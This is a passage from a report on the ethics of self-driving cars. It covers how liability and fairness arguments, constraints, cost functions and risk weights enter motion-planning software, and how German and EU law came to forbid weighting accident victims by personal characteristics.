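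Where people share too few commitments, Brändle and Schmidt suggest applying the rules for human drivers to self-driving cars as a stopgap. They find this unsatisfying because traffic law relies on ideas that are hard to program, such as anticipatory driving, and because a machine could follow better rules than a human can. They also accept that a society might justifiably refuse to allow self-driving cars. The method is better at excluding bad rules than at choosing between two defensible ones. Critics can also ask who decides which citizens count as reasonable.

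### Should passengers bear more of the risk?

Kauppinen develops the fairness argument furthest. He borrows an idea from the ethics of self-defence, that people can lose their right not to suffer a certain harm even if they don't deserve to suffer it. On his account, a person is liable to bear the risk of an accident if they could have known that their action might create a dangerous situation, acted voluntarily, and had a reasonable alternative. Anyone who can direct the danger should then normally direct it towards the liable person.

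In Kauppinen's main example, Jerry keeps his self-driving car well maintained, but a freak event sends it out of control. It can hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen concludes that by default the car should put Jerry at greater risk, because he chose to travel in a heavy machine that he knew could endanger others, while Janey only lay down in a park. But Jerry took every precaution, so his liability is small and Janey should ideally share the risk. The software could do this with a lottery, perhaps with a four in five chance of risking Jerry's life and a one in five chance of risking Janey's.

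The three-option case does not need a lottery. If the pedestrian's risk counts w times as much as the passenger's, A scores 8w + 1 and B scores 5w + 5. B scores lower when w is greater than 4/3, so a designer who minimises total risk would switch from A to B if they counted the pedestrian's risk just over a third more heavily than the passenger's.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that a user whose car crashes did only what other users do, and "was simply unlucky". Kauppinen replies that bad luck removes blame but not liability, which depends on who foreseeably created the danger. This seems right about Jerry, but it is less clear for other passengers. A child in the back seat did not choose to ride, and a blind person with no bus service may have had no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen's conditions would exempt both from liability, but the car may be unable to identify them. Pedestrians also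 benefit from traffic that brings them food and ambulances, and Janey may have come to the park by car. The more people are both passengers and pedestrians, the weaker the case for treating passengers as the ones who impose the risk.

Kauppinen leaves open whether a human driver in Jerry's position may save their own life, because morality may not require anyone to sacrifice their life. A programmer's life is not at stake, so the programmer cannot claim the same permission on the driver's behalf. Kauppinen also rejects settings that let buyers protect themselves by endangering a stranger, because agreeing in advance to a tiny risk is much less demanding than accepting near-certain death.

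Bonnefon and colleagues found that people were reluctant to buy cars that would sacrifice them, which suggests that Kauppinen's rule could slow sales. But Krügel and Uhl found that participants who had to position a car between other road users accepted some risk themselves to make others safer. Buyers may be more willing to accept a small increase in risk than a car that would sacrifice them in a hypothetical crash.

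### Pedestrians who break the rules

The same argument can count against pedestrians. In another of Kauppinen's cases, three students race home and jump over a wall in front of a truck. The driver, Ricky, cannot stop in time and can avoid them only by steering onto the footpath, where Sven is walking. Kauppinen thinks Ricky must not steer towards Sven, even to save three lives, because the students created the danger. He supports this with Scanlon's idea that people have a weaker complaint about a harm if they had a real chance to avoid it. He adds that a moral code that ignored responsibility would give people less reason to be careful.

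Kauppinen then changes the case so that the three are marathon runners whom misleading signs have sent onto an open road. They still caused the danger, but they could not have known, so he thinks the driver should minimise the harm by steering towards the one pedestrian. What matters is recklessness, and breaking a traffic rule is poor evidence of it. Elaine Herzberg crossed illegally in Tempe, but the layout of the road seemed to invite it. A small child who runs into the road also breaks a rule without being reckless.

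Kauppinen accepts that cars will not be able to read such situations in the near future. He considers requiring human drivers to take over in crowded areas, which would probably cause more crashes but might spare some people who did nothing to create the danger. This is not very promising, because handovers are slow and human drivers treat some pedestrians worse than others.

Losing some protection can mean either that a car will not endanger a third person to save the rule-breaker, or that it will take less care to avoid hitting the rule-breaker in the first place. Kauppinen's case supports only the first, because Ricky has no time to brake. It would not excuse a car for braking late, or for being designed without jaywalkers in mind, as Uber's was. Discounting a pedestrian's risk in the planning software could easily make a car take less care. If a car using maximin on the three options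 counted the pedestrian's risk at less than 62.5 per cent of its full value, it would switch from B to A, and the pedestrian's chance of dying would rise from 5 to 8 per cent.

The first kind of limit does not require the car to judge fault. Lawlor argues from drivers' moral and legal responsibilities that a car should not swerve if that would put the risk on someone else. This rule protects Sven no matter why the students were in the road. It also protects the lone pedestrian in the marathon case, so the three runners would die, although they did nothing wrong and Kauppinen would have the car save them.

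## How is a moral principle written into driving software?

Lawlor's rule forbids a manoeuvre, so planning software can treat it as a constraint. Maximin and the utilitarian rule rank manoeuvres from best to worst, so they belong in the cost function. Engineers have built planners that use both constraints and cost functions, and each time they had to choose numbers that the philosophical arguments do not determine.

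### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

The Stanford engineers Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, worked out this correspondence between moral theories and software. Their simplest example of a cost function steers a car along a chosen path:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's predicted distance from the path at moment i, δ is the steering angle, and C₁ and C₂ are weights. Raising C₁ makes the car follow the path closely, even if it has to steer abruptly, while raising C₂ makes it steer gently and drift a little from the path.

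An engineer could protect pedestrians by adding a third term that penalizes hitting one a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel. Gerdes and Thornton advise against this, partly because very unequal weights can produce erratic commands, and partly because a trade-off hides how much more a collision matters. They would instead make avoiding collisions a constraint, so that the car avoids a collision whenever some combination of steering and braking makes that possible.

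Sometimes no path satisfies every constraint, which is the mathematical form of a dilemma. Engineers handle this with soft constraints, which hold as long as some path satisfies them all and otherwise become very large penalties. The relative size of the penalties sets the priorities. Gerdes and Thornton would have the car avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, then other vehicles, then other objects. They based this order only on the type of object because they doubted that a car could estimate injuries reliably. Applied strictly, the rule would send a car into an oncoming lorry to avoid nudging a cyclist at walking pace. They accept that it will sometimes produce a worse outcome, and think society might tolerate that in return for clear priorities.

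They treated traffic law differently, as a cost, because human drivers do. Drivers roll through stop signs and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. In one simulation, an obstacle blocks the car's lane on a two-lane road with a hard shoulder. If the lane edges are strict constraints, the car stops behind the obstacle indefinitely and blocks the lane for everyone else. If they are soft constraints, it can pass. Suppose the cost is 50 points for waiting, 30 for using the shoulder, and 10 for crossing the centre line where overtaking is legal or 500 where it isn't. The car then overtakes on the left where that is legal and uses the shoulder where it isn't. If overtaking is illegal and the shoulder is also blocked, the car waits.

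Gerdes and Thornton draw on virtue ethics to adjust these weights to the vehicle's role. A good chauffeur drives smoothly, so an automated taxi might put more weight on comfort. An automated ambulance might leave pedestrians a wider margin, and it would need a lower weight on red lights, which the law already lets human ambulance drivers pass. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, used the same theory to weigh path-following, obstacle avoidance and traffic law against one another, and tested the results on a real car at an obstruction beside a double yellow line. Virtue ethics gives a reason to raise or lower a weight, but it does not determine by how much.

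### Approaching a crossing the car cannot see

*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) starts from the premise that a car's speed should depend on how much uncertainty there is about the road. In the test scene, a large vehicle blocks the view of a crossing on a two-lane road.

The controller models the approach as a partially observable Markov decision process, a method for choosing actions when some facts are hidden. The software estimates the probability that someone is crossing, updates it with each sensor reading, and applies the acceleration with the best expected result. For example, suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that someone is in the hidden area, equally likely to be anywhere in it. If the sensors then show that half of the area is empty, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, and the car can slow down less.

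The researchers chose the controller's goals through value sensitive design, in which designers identify what the people affected care about, turn it into specifications, test the product and revise it. They worked with three values: safety, legality and mobility. Thornton, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning*, ran a first version in real time on an experimental car on a closed course, and Thornton's thesis adds a second version. These tests establish that a car can make the calculation as it drives, but cannot establish how pedestrians on public roads would fare. The designers also still had to decide how much a 1 per cent chance of a pedestrian should slow the car.

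### When may a car break a traffic rule?

By 2022 Gerdes had moved to a stricter view of traffic law. According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the new work grew out of the question of whether Ford's policy of always following the law should apply to automated driving. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), Gerdes and five co-authors answered that it should, with one exception. They note that speeding drivers cannot defend themselves in law by pointing out that everyone else speeds. They also want lawmakers to be able to change how the cars behave by changing the traffic code, which works only if the cars obey it.

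The exception follows the necessity defence in American law. A car may break a rule if that is necessary to avoid or soften an imminent collision, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying would do greater harm, and the car's manoeuvre does not breach the duty of care to anyone else. Vague rules leave more room for interpretation. Where the traffic code bans crossing the centre line except to pass an obstruction, the software may count a double-parked van as an obstruction.

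D'Amato and colleagues turn these principles into three zones around the car. The outermost zone keeps the ride comfortable. The middle zone, the duty-of-care envelope, is the smallest distance that reasonable care allows for the car's speed and the road surface. The innermost, the collision envelope, lies just beyond the bodywork. If somebody steps into the car's way, the planner first gives up comfort, then the duty-of-care distance to that person, and then, if a collision is imminent, compliance with the traffic code. Throughout, it keeps the duty-of-care distance to everyone else.

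In their example of Lawlor's rule as a constraint, a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line. If the opposite lane is empty, the self-driving car crosses the line and drives round the pedestrian. If an oncoming car is too close, the self-driving car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even if it will still hit the pedestrian.

The constraint applies however small the danger to the third person. Merely entering the oncoming car's envelope breaches the duty, so a pedestrian could die even though a swerve would only have made the oncoming driver brake sharply. How often that happens depends on the size of the envelope, and D'Amato and colleagues warn that a very cautious envelope removes escape routes.

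They present the proposal as an answer to the trolley problem that needs no "endless philosophical debate". But it rests on a philosophical theory, that drivers' moral duties are those set by a social contract expressed in law. They also cite Thomson in support of putting rights before utility, though in her 1985 article she allowed the bystander to turn the trolley towards one person, and their car may not make the equivalent turn.

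### A formula for following distance

An envelope needs a size in metres, and American traffic codes ask only for a following distance that is "reasonable and prudent". Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel had bought, offered a formula. It is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. If every car followed the rules, there should be no collisions. The minimum gap between two cars in a lane is

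d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap |
| v, u | Speeds of the following car and the car ahead |
| ρ | Time the following car takes to respond |
| a | Hardest the following car might accelerate during that time |
| b | Least braking the following car will then apply |
| B | Hardest braking the car ahead might apply |

The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the stopping distance of the car ahead.

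Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and B is 8 m/s². If b is 4 m/s², the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If b is 6 m/s², the braking term falls to 36.8 and the gap falls to 22 metres.

The choice between 4 and 6 m/s² decides how much danger people accept for the sake of traffic flow. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane can carry about 1,600 cars an hour at the longer gap and 2,700 at the shorter one. If a car keeps the shorter gap of 22 metres but can only brake at 4 m/s², perhaps because the road is wet, and the car ahead brakes at 8, it will hit that car at about 44 km/h. The people ahead share that risk without having chosen the gap. Even when the brakes work as assumed, stopping at 6 m/s² puts the driver behind in more danger than stopping at 4.

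*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates the RSS rules into a logic of obligation and permission, notes that the rules separate assertive from aggressive driving and that this line depends on what a particular society accepts, so a proof cannot establish where it falls. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used theorem-proving software to prove that cars obeying the rule for following distance do not collide. But the proof assumes that the cars brake as modeled, so a developer can't use it to determine whether 4 or 6 is the right figure.

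IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the engineers' association IEEE, lists what a safety model has to assume about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake. It leaves the values to developers and regulators. A developer who follows it has to acknowledge making an assumption about braking, but can still pick a figure that allows a shorter gap to the car ahead.

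### A planner that combines five principles

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, presents a planner that can divide the risk that remains when the rules fail, which RSS offers no way to do. Before choosing a path, the planner estimates the risk that each candidate would impose on each road user.

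As in Goodall's formula, risk is probability times harm. A neural network predicts where other people will go, with a margin of uncertainty, and the software works out how likely the paths are to meet. The harm to person A depends on the change in speed that A would suffer in a collision with B:

Δv = m_B/(m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2v_A v_B cos α)

H = 1/(1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The constants c come from American crash records, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability of a serious injury. When a 1,500 kg car at 50 km/h hits a 75 kg pedestrian standing still, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The formula has different constants for people not protected by a vehicle, and it leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

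A path's risk to a person is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any point along it. The first of the five principles is a maximum acceptable risk. The planner uses a path above the limit only when nothing better is available, and it then ignores comfort and travel time and considers risk alone. In all other cases it adds the costs of risk, comfort and mobility. The risk cost is

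J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across everyone involved, which is the utilitarian element.
- J_E is the average gap in risk between each pair of people.
- J_M is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability, raised to a chosen power.
- J_R adds up the risks of people who share responsibility for the danger, each multiplied by a number from 0 to just under 1. Subtracting it makes their risk count for less.

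The w terms are weights, and options A and B from the previous chapter show how much they matter. Option A gave the pedestrian an 8 per cent chance of dying and the passenger 1 per cent, while B gave both 5 per cent. A's average is 4.5 and its gap is 7, while B's average is 5 and its gap is 0. With just these two terms, A scores better only if the average has more than 14 times the weight of the gap.

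The third term, J_M, differs from Leben's maximin, which compares people's chances of survival. J_M leaves out the probability of a collision, so a path with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash at 80 km/h scores worse than one with a 50% chance of a crash at 30 km/h.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others written by hand to be dangerous. The other road users followed fixed courses and did not react to the car, so the researchers could not test the responsibility principle. They gave the remaining principles equal weight. They compared the ethical planner with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard planner, which ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner's car faced about the same risk as the selfish one, while people outside it, especially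 pedestrians and cyclists, faced less. The harm in the simulated crashes followed the same pattern less clearly, which the researchers attributed partly to the small number of crashes.

Geisslinger's doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which had Leben among its examiners, quantifies the harm. The weights for this run came from an online survey of 247 people, mostly young men and mostly in Germany. Their mean weights were 0.53 for the average risk, 0.12 for the gap and 0.35 for the greatest harm. The table adds up the harm scores of everyone hurt in the 2,000 scenarios. The figures for other vehicles are the totals for everyone outside the car minus those for unprotected road users.

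| Planner | People in the self-driving car | People in other vehicles | Pedestrians, cyclists and other unprotected people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ignores risk | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical, combined weights | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Average risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Gap in risk only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
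| Greatest harm only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

By far the largest gain comes from considering risk at all, since even the selfish planner causes little more than half as much harm as the standard one. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cuts the harm to unprotected people by 56 per cent and raises the harm to its own passengers by 6 per cent. Geisslinger describes this as shifting harm from vulnerable people to the self-driving car. But about two-thirds of the added harm falls on people in other vehicles, who had no more say than the pedestrians.

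The case for combining principles is weaker. Minimising average risk alone produced the lowest total and protected pedestrians and cyclists almost as well as the combination did. The gap principle protected them best, but passengers fared much worse. The greatest-harm principle did almost as badly as ignoring risk, although the survey had given it a third of the weight. Differences of a few tenths could easily change with another set of scenarios, and the weights came from a small group of people who had not seen these results.

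The limit on acceptable risk may matter more than the weights. In another run, Geisslinger added a limit of 10⁻⁵ to the combined planner, and total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. With a stricter limit of 10⁻⁶, it rose to 12.73, probably because slowing down or stopping can cause a crash when the other vehicles never react. In a separate example with no written rule about overtaking, a car behind a slow scooter overtook it despite heavy oncoming traffic when there was no limit, but stayed behind it with a limit of 10⁻⁷.

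The scenarios are much harder than ordinary traffic, and the winning planners in a 2023 competition solved no more than half of such problems. At the time of publication, the university's press office said the software had run only in simulation and that tests on a research car would follow (TUM, 2023).

### Risk from the other person's point of view

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that existing planners, including the one from Munich, calculate risk only from the self-driving car's point of view. For example, when the car overtakes a slower vehicle through the other driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, its software calculates a low risk because it has the car's planned path. The risk is higher from the other driver's point of view, because the car appears without warning.

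Tolksdorf and colleagues say the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each road user and in how well each can predict the other. The second criticism is correct, but the first seems mistaken, because the planner's harm formula uses both road users' masses and treats unprotected people separately.

Their planner calculates each risk twice, once using the car's uncertainty about where the other road user will go and once using that road user's estimated uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" version minimises the first figure, an "altruistic" version the second, and a "collective" version their average. All three also try to keep to a planned route and speed.

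The researchers ran 683 scenarios from the collection the Munich group used, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on motorways or where lanes merge. They set the other road users' uncertainty about the car to low, moderate or high. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car waited for it to pass. In one merge, the collective car sped up into a narrow gap when the others could predict its movements well. Otherwise, it slowed down and took a larger gap.

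Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the calculated risk for every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and raised the risk for its own car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. At the T-junctions it covered about 1 per cent less distance in the same time. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put its own car at much greater risk without consistently making other road users much safer than the collective version did.

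These are changes in the quantity that the collective planner is built to reduce, not in the number of injuries, so some improvement was to be expected. The researchers also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still rudimentary. And they made a moral decision to count a risk as higher when the person facing it can't predict it. One reason for this is practical, since a surprised driver may brake or swerve, but the simulated drivers never reacted to anything. The remaining reason is that people have a claim not to face dangers they can't predict. Many philosophers would accept this, but it needs its own argument.

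### When no line of code contains the rule

An engineer can find and change the weight that any of these planners gives to a pedestrian, but in a single trained neural network that weight is spread across millions of numbers that nobody chose individually.

Developers can train such a network by trial and error in simulation, using a score called a reward, and a moral principle becomes a term in that reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger and colleagues (2025) reward the network mainly for how much of its route it completes. An infraction either ends the run or multiplies the reward by a factor below one. Ending the run resembles a constraint and the multiplier resembles a cost, but both apply only during training. The finished network tends to avoid whatever lowered its score, but it contains no prohibition.

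The size of the penalty is still a moral choice, as the hidden crossing shows. Slowing from 50 to 41 km/h delayed each car by about 0.8 seconds, and someone stepped out once in a million passes. If the reward takes off one point for each second of delay, slowing down earns a higher reward only if the collision penalty is more than about 800,000 points. With a penalty of 100,000, a well-trained network would learn to keep its speed. Even with the right penalty, it might never encounter the pedestrian in training, so developers show it rare events more often than they happen. If they make the pedestrian a hundred times more common, a penalty of about 8,000 is enough to make the car slow down. Changing the mix of training examples therefore has the same effect as changing a moral weight, though it may look like a purely technical choice.

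*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses both methods. It trains a network with a penalty for risk to road users and replays rare, dangerous events more often. The risk is calculated much as in Munich, from the probability and severity of a collision. Training alone may not be enough at hidden crossings. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports that both purely data-driven planners and planners that follow fixed rules struggle with pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind an obstacle. Its alternative keeps an explicit estimate of what may be hidden, as Thornton's controller did.

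Developers can also leave the network unchanged and check its output. Before the car acts, ordinary code compares the proposed path with written rules, such as the RSS distance or the duty-of-care envelope, and substitutes a safer manoeuvre if the path breaks one. These rules are again written in code that an engineer or regulator can read. But the check only rejects paths that break a rule, so a network that always passes cyclists at the smallest permitted distance will never fail it, however unfairly it divides the risk.

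A finer check scores several proposed paths and picks the best. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes scoring paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people involved. The collective risk cost of Tolksdorf and colleagues could also serve as a score. Scoring makes the weights visible again, and someone has to choose them.

Both checks are only as reliable as the information they receive. Until 1.5 seconds before the crash in Tempe, Uber's software predicted that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane. A rule against driving into pedestrians would have let the car continue if it had relied on that prediction.

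## Which of the philosophers' conclusions have become law?

Developers choose most of the weights in a planner without guidance from statute. But lawmakers in Germany and the European Union have settled one question by forbidding software to weigh lives by age, sex or other personal features. Philosophers had disagreed about this. Leben's algorithm, for example, would use a person's age where it affects their chance of survival. The rule went from an ethics commission to a German act and then to an EU regulation in about five years, and the documents show fairly well how much philosophers influenced it.

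### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving in 2016, and it reported in June 2017. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. Four members, including Di Fabio, were serving or former judges, prosecutors or law professors. Three worked in philosophy or ethics: Matthias Lutz-Bachmann, Christoph Lütge and Armin Grunwald, who also advised parliament on technology. The others included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, the president of a national motoring club, a consumer advocate and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. The criminal lawyer Eric Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm.

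The transport ministry (BMVI) published the Commission's 20 rules in *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Many concern licensing, liability, data and the handover of control. Rule 5 asks designers to keep dilemma situations from arising, for example by making cars drive defensively or restricting them to traffic they can handle. Rule 7 puts human life before property and animals. The Commission knew that a car following this rule might hit a road tanker to avoid people and cause an oil spill that hurts more people than the car would have hit. It kept the rule because cars could follow it with existing technology and it would work in most cases.

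Rule 8 concerns the choice between one human life and another. The Commission thought that such a choice depends on the particular situation, so nobody can program it in an "ethically unquestionable" way. A German court can excuse a driver who unlawfully kills one person to save several, but it judges after the event, when the circumstances are known. The Commission doubted that a programmer could turn such a judgement into a general instruction.

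Rule 9 bans software from distinguishing between people by "age, gender, physical or mental constitution" in an unavoidable accident. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The Commission tried to reconcile them by judging the software before anyone knows who will crash. If the software lowers every road user's risk equally, it is in everyone's interest, including the people it later kills. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin had used a similar ex ante argument to defend allowing self-driving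 cars at all.

Lowering everyone's risk equally is hard. Suppose a car must hit either a lone walker or a group of three, and each is equally likely to be in the car's lane. A car that always keeps its lane hits two people per crash on average, while a car that always spares the group hits one. But sparing the group raises the lone walker's chance of being hit from one half to certainty. It benefits only people who would be in the group in more than half of such emergencies, so someone who usually walks alone is worse off.

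The Commission did not accept all the argument's consequences. It refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, but thought "a different decision" might be necessary when several people are already in danger. It seemed reasonable, for example, that a car without brakes sliding towards a crossing with five people at one end and one at the other should take the course that kills the fewest people. The members could not agree on this and recommended further study.

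They also left the treatment of passengers unsettled. The Commission held that nobody has to give up their own life for others, so a car need not automatically put its occupants last, but also that occupants must not sacrifice uninvolved people. In Kauppinen's example, a runaway car must either hit Janey in the park or take its passenger, Jerry, into a ravine, and neither choice satisfies both statements. The Commission called protecting uninvolved people the fundamental principle, which suggests that it would protect Janey rather than hold the lottery Kauppinen proposed.

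### From the report to the statute book

The government adopted an action plan to implement the rules on 23 August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017), a law firm's summary. In July 2021 parliament amended the road traffic act to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. Section 1e of the act, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's text of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires such a car to have an accident-avoidance system that

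- aims to avoid and reduce harm;
- takes account of the importance of different legal interests when it must harm one or another, and gives human life the highest priority;
- does not weigh people by personal characteristics when it must endanger one life or another.

These requirements were still in the act after parliament last amended it, on 12 May 2026. They do not apply to cars that drive themselves but have a driver who must take over on request. Section 1a covers those cars, and its list of technical requirements contains no equivalent rule.

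The EU followed in August 2022 with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs type-approval (the official check that a model meets technical rules) for the automated driving systems of fully automated vehicles. Point 2.1.1.1 of its Annex II reads like a translation of the German act. Both apply the ban in cases of "unavoidable alternative risk to human life", a phrase more natural in German legal prose than in English. Point 2.1.1.2 adds that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside.

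Germany had adopted nearly the same rule about outsiders six weeks earlier, in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the decree that implements the German act. German lawyers call the rule the "Mercedes rule", after a company representative who said that self-driving Mercedes cars would put their occupants first. Both texts were probably in draft at the same time, so the dates do not establish which influenced the other.

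| Ethics Commission, 2017 | German law | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Put human life before property and animals | Human life has the highest priority | Human life has the highest priority |
| Ignore personal features | Included | Included |
| Do not offset victims against one another | No such rule | No such rule |
| Do not sacrifice people who are not involved | Weaker: do not rank people outside the car below its occupants | The same weaker rule |
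| Prevent dilemmas through anticipatory driving | The system must aim to avoid and reduce harm | The system must anticipate hazards, including pedestrians hidden from view |

Geisslinger's "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, would break the rule about outsiders. A manufacturer that counted harm to its passengers double would also break it in an emergency. The rule only forbids ranking outsiders lower, so a planner that counted everyone equally or gave extra weight to a pedestrian's risk would comply.

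Another requirement applies to the parked van and the hidden crossing. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers should normally not accelerate or brake harder than 2.4 m/s². With a half-second reaction, a shuttle that kept to this limit could stop within 15 metres only if it were travelling at about 27 km/h or less, compared with 41 km/h for the car that brakes hard. The regulation allows harder braking in an emergency, depending on the risk to occupants and other road users. The designer therefore has to choose between having the shuttle pass the van slowly and having it pass faster, with the risk that an emergency stop might throw standing passengers to the floor.

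The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changes the article on scope, some definitions and Annex III, and adds an annex on cars that park themselves. It leaves Annex II alone, so points 2.1.1.1 and 2.1.1.2 remain in the version consolidated on 24 March 2026. The amendment also lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, at first only for automated parking. Those cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h, which is slow enough for the new annex to require what the Ethics Commission's rule 5 hoped for, that the system avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path.

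### What the ban leaves open

*The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, by Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), one of whom had sat on the Ethics Commission, lists questions the act does not answer. The act does not define "personal characteristics". Age, sex and ethnicity presumably count, but it is unclear whether breaking a traffic rule does. If it does, a car may not prefer a law-abiding pedestrian to a jaywalker, and developers could not apply Kauppinen's argument that reckless people should bear more risk. If it does not, a developer could give someone like Elaine Herzberg less protection for crossing in the wrong place.

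Kriebitz and colleagues also find no clear answer on whether a car may sacrifice fewer people to save more. They think it plausible that the act follows the constitutional court and forbids this, but the text contains no explicit ban. A requirement to reduce harm could equally support steering towards the smaller group. They want the state to decide because they think companies lack the moral legitimacy to do so. They accept that the matter was not urgent while few self-driving cars were on the road.

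The EU regulation tells designers to take road users' vulnerability into account (point 2.1.2), but it also bans any weighting by personal characteristics in a dilemma (point 2.1.1.1). A planner can satisfy both points by using different injury formulas for people inside and outside vehicles, because a pedestrian is more vulnerable than a car passenger and walking is not a personal characteristic. Geisslinger's planner does this and leaves out age and gender. Older people are also more vulnerable, which Leben would count as a reason to steer away from them, but the ban appears to forbid this in a dilemma, whatever the reason for it.

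German traffic rules require drivers to slow down and be ready to brake near children, older people and people who need help, and section 1e requires the automated system to obey the rules for drivers. A car should therefore slow down when it recognises a child at the kerb, but must not let the child's age influence a choice between two lives. The planner does not handle these two tasks separately. A car passing between a child and an adult has to decide how much room to give each, and every centimetre moves a little risk from one to the other. If such small, continuous choices count as an "unavoidable alternative risk", the law forbids giving the child more room. If the term covers only a crash that is already certain, the ban is narrower than it sounds and will rarely apply. The second reading seems closer to the drafters' purpose.

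Checking compliance is also difficult. An engineer can confirm that a cost function contains no term for age, but cannot check a single neural network this way, and the network may have learned from training examples to brake differently for different people. German law requires a system that does not "provide for" such weighting, which fits a written program better than a trained network. To check a network, an authority would have to test how the car behaves towards mannequins of different sizes and builds, and neither the act nor the two points in the EU regulation requires such a test.

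### Did philosophers cause the rule?

German constitutional law is a strong rival explanation. In 2005 parliament allowed the armed forces to shoot down aircraft that hijackers were about to use as weapons. On 15 February 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this power because it violated the right to life and the guarantee of human dignity in Article 1 of the constitution, which declares dignity inviolable. The court reasoned that the state would be using innocent passengers merely as a means of saving others.

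The Ethics Commission cited this judgment in explaining why software must not select victims. It conceded that constitutional lawyers and ethicists dispute the judgment, but wrote that lawmakers should observe it. The Commission was deferring to a court more than drawing a conclusion from moral argument. Other parts of German law support the same conclusion. The constitution's equality clause names sex and disability but not age, and criminal lawyers fill that gap by holding that a life does not count for less because the person has fewer years left. Hilgendorf's working group could have derived the ban on personal features from these materials without using the literature on self-driving cars.

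The trolley problem had less influence than its fame suggests. The Commission mentions it by name and describes it as familiar "in a legal context", but its footnote cites a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel, published 16 years before Foot's, rather than Foot or Thomson. In Welzel's case, a runaway goods wagon is about to hit a passenger train, and a railway official switches the points so that the wagon kills three workers instead. Welzel asked whether the official was to blame, which differs from both Foot and Thomson's puzzle and the question of what instruction to give every car in advance. Rule 8, which contrasts unlawful and culpable acts, clearly belongs to Welzel's tradition.

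The Commission recognized the limits of both precedents. When programmers write the software, nobody knows who will be hurt, whereas the passengers of a hijacked plane are already on board and the people on the trolley tracks are already in place. The Commission's official report thus includes the certainty objection to trolley cases, which helped keep open the question of whether the number of victims should count.

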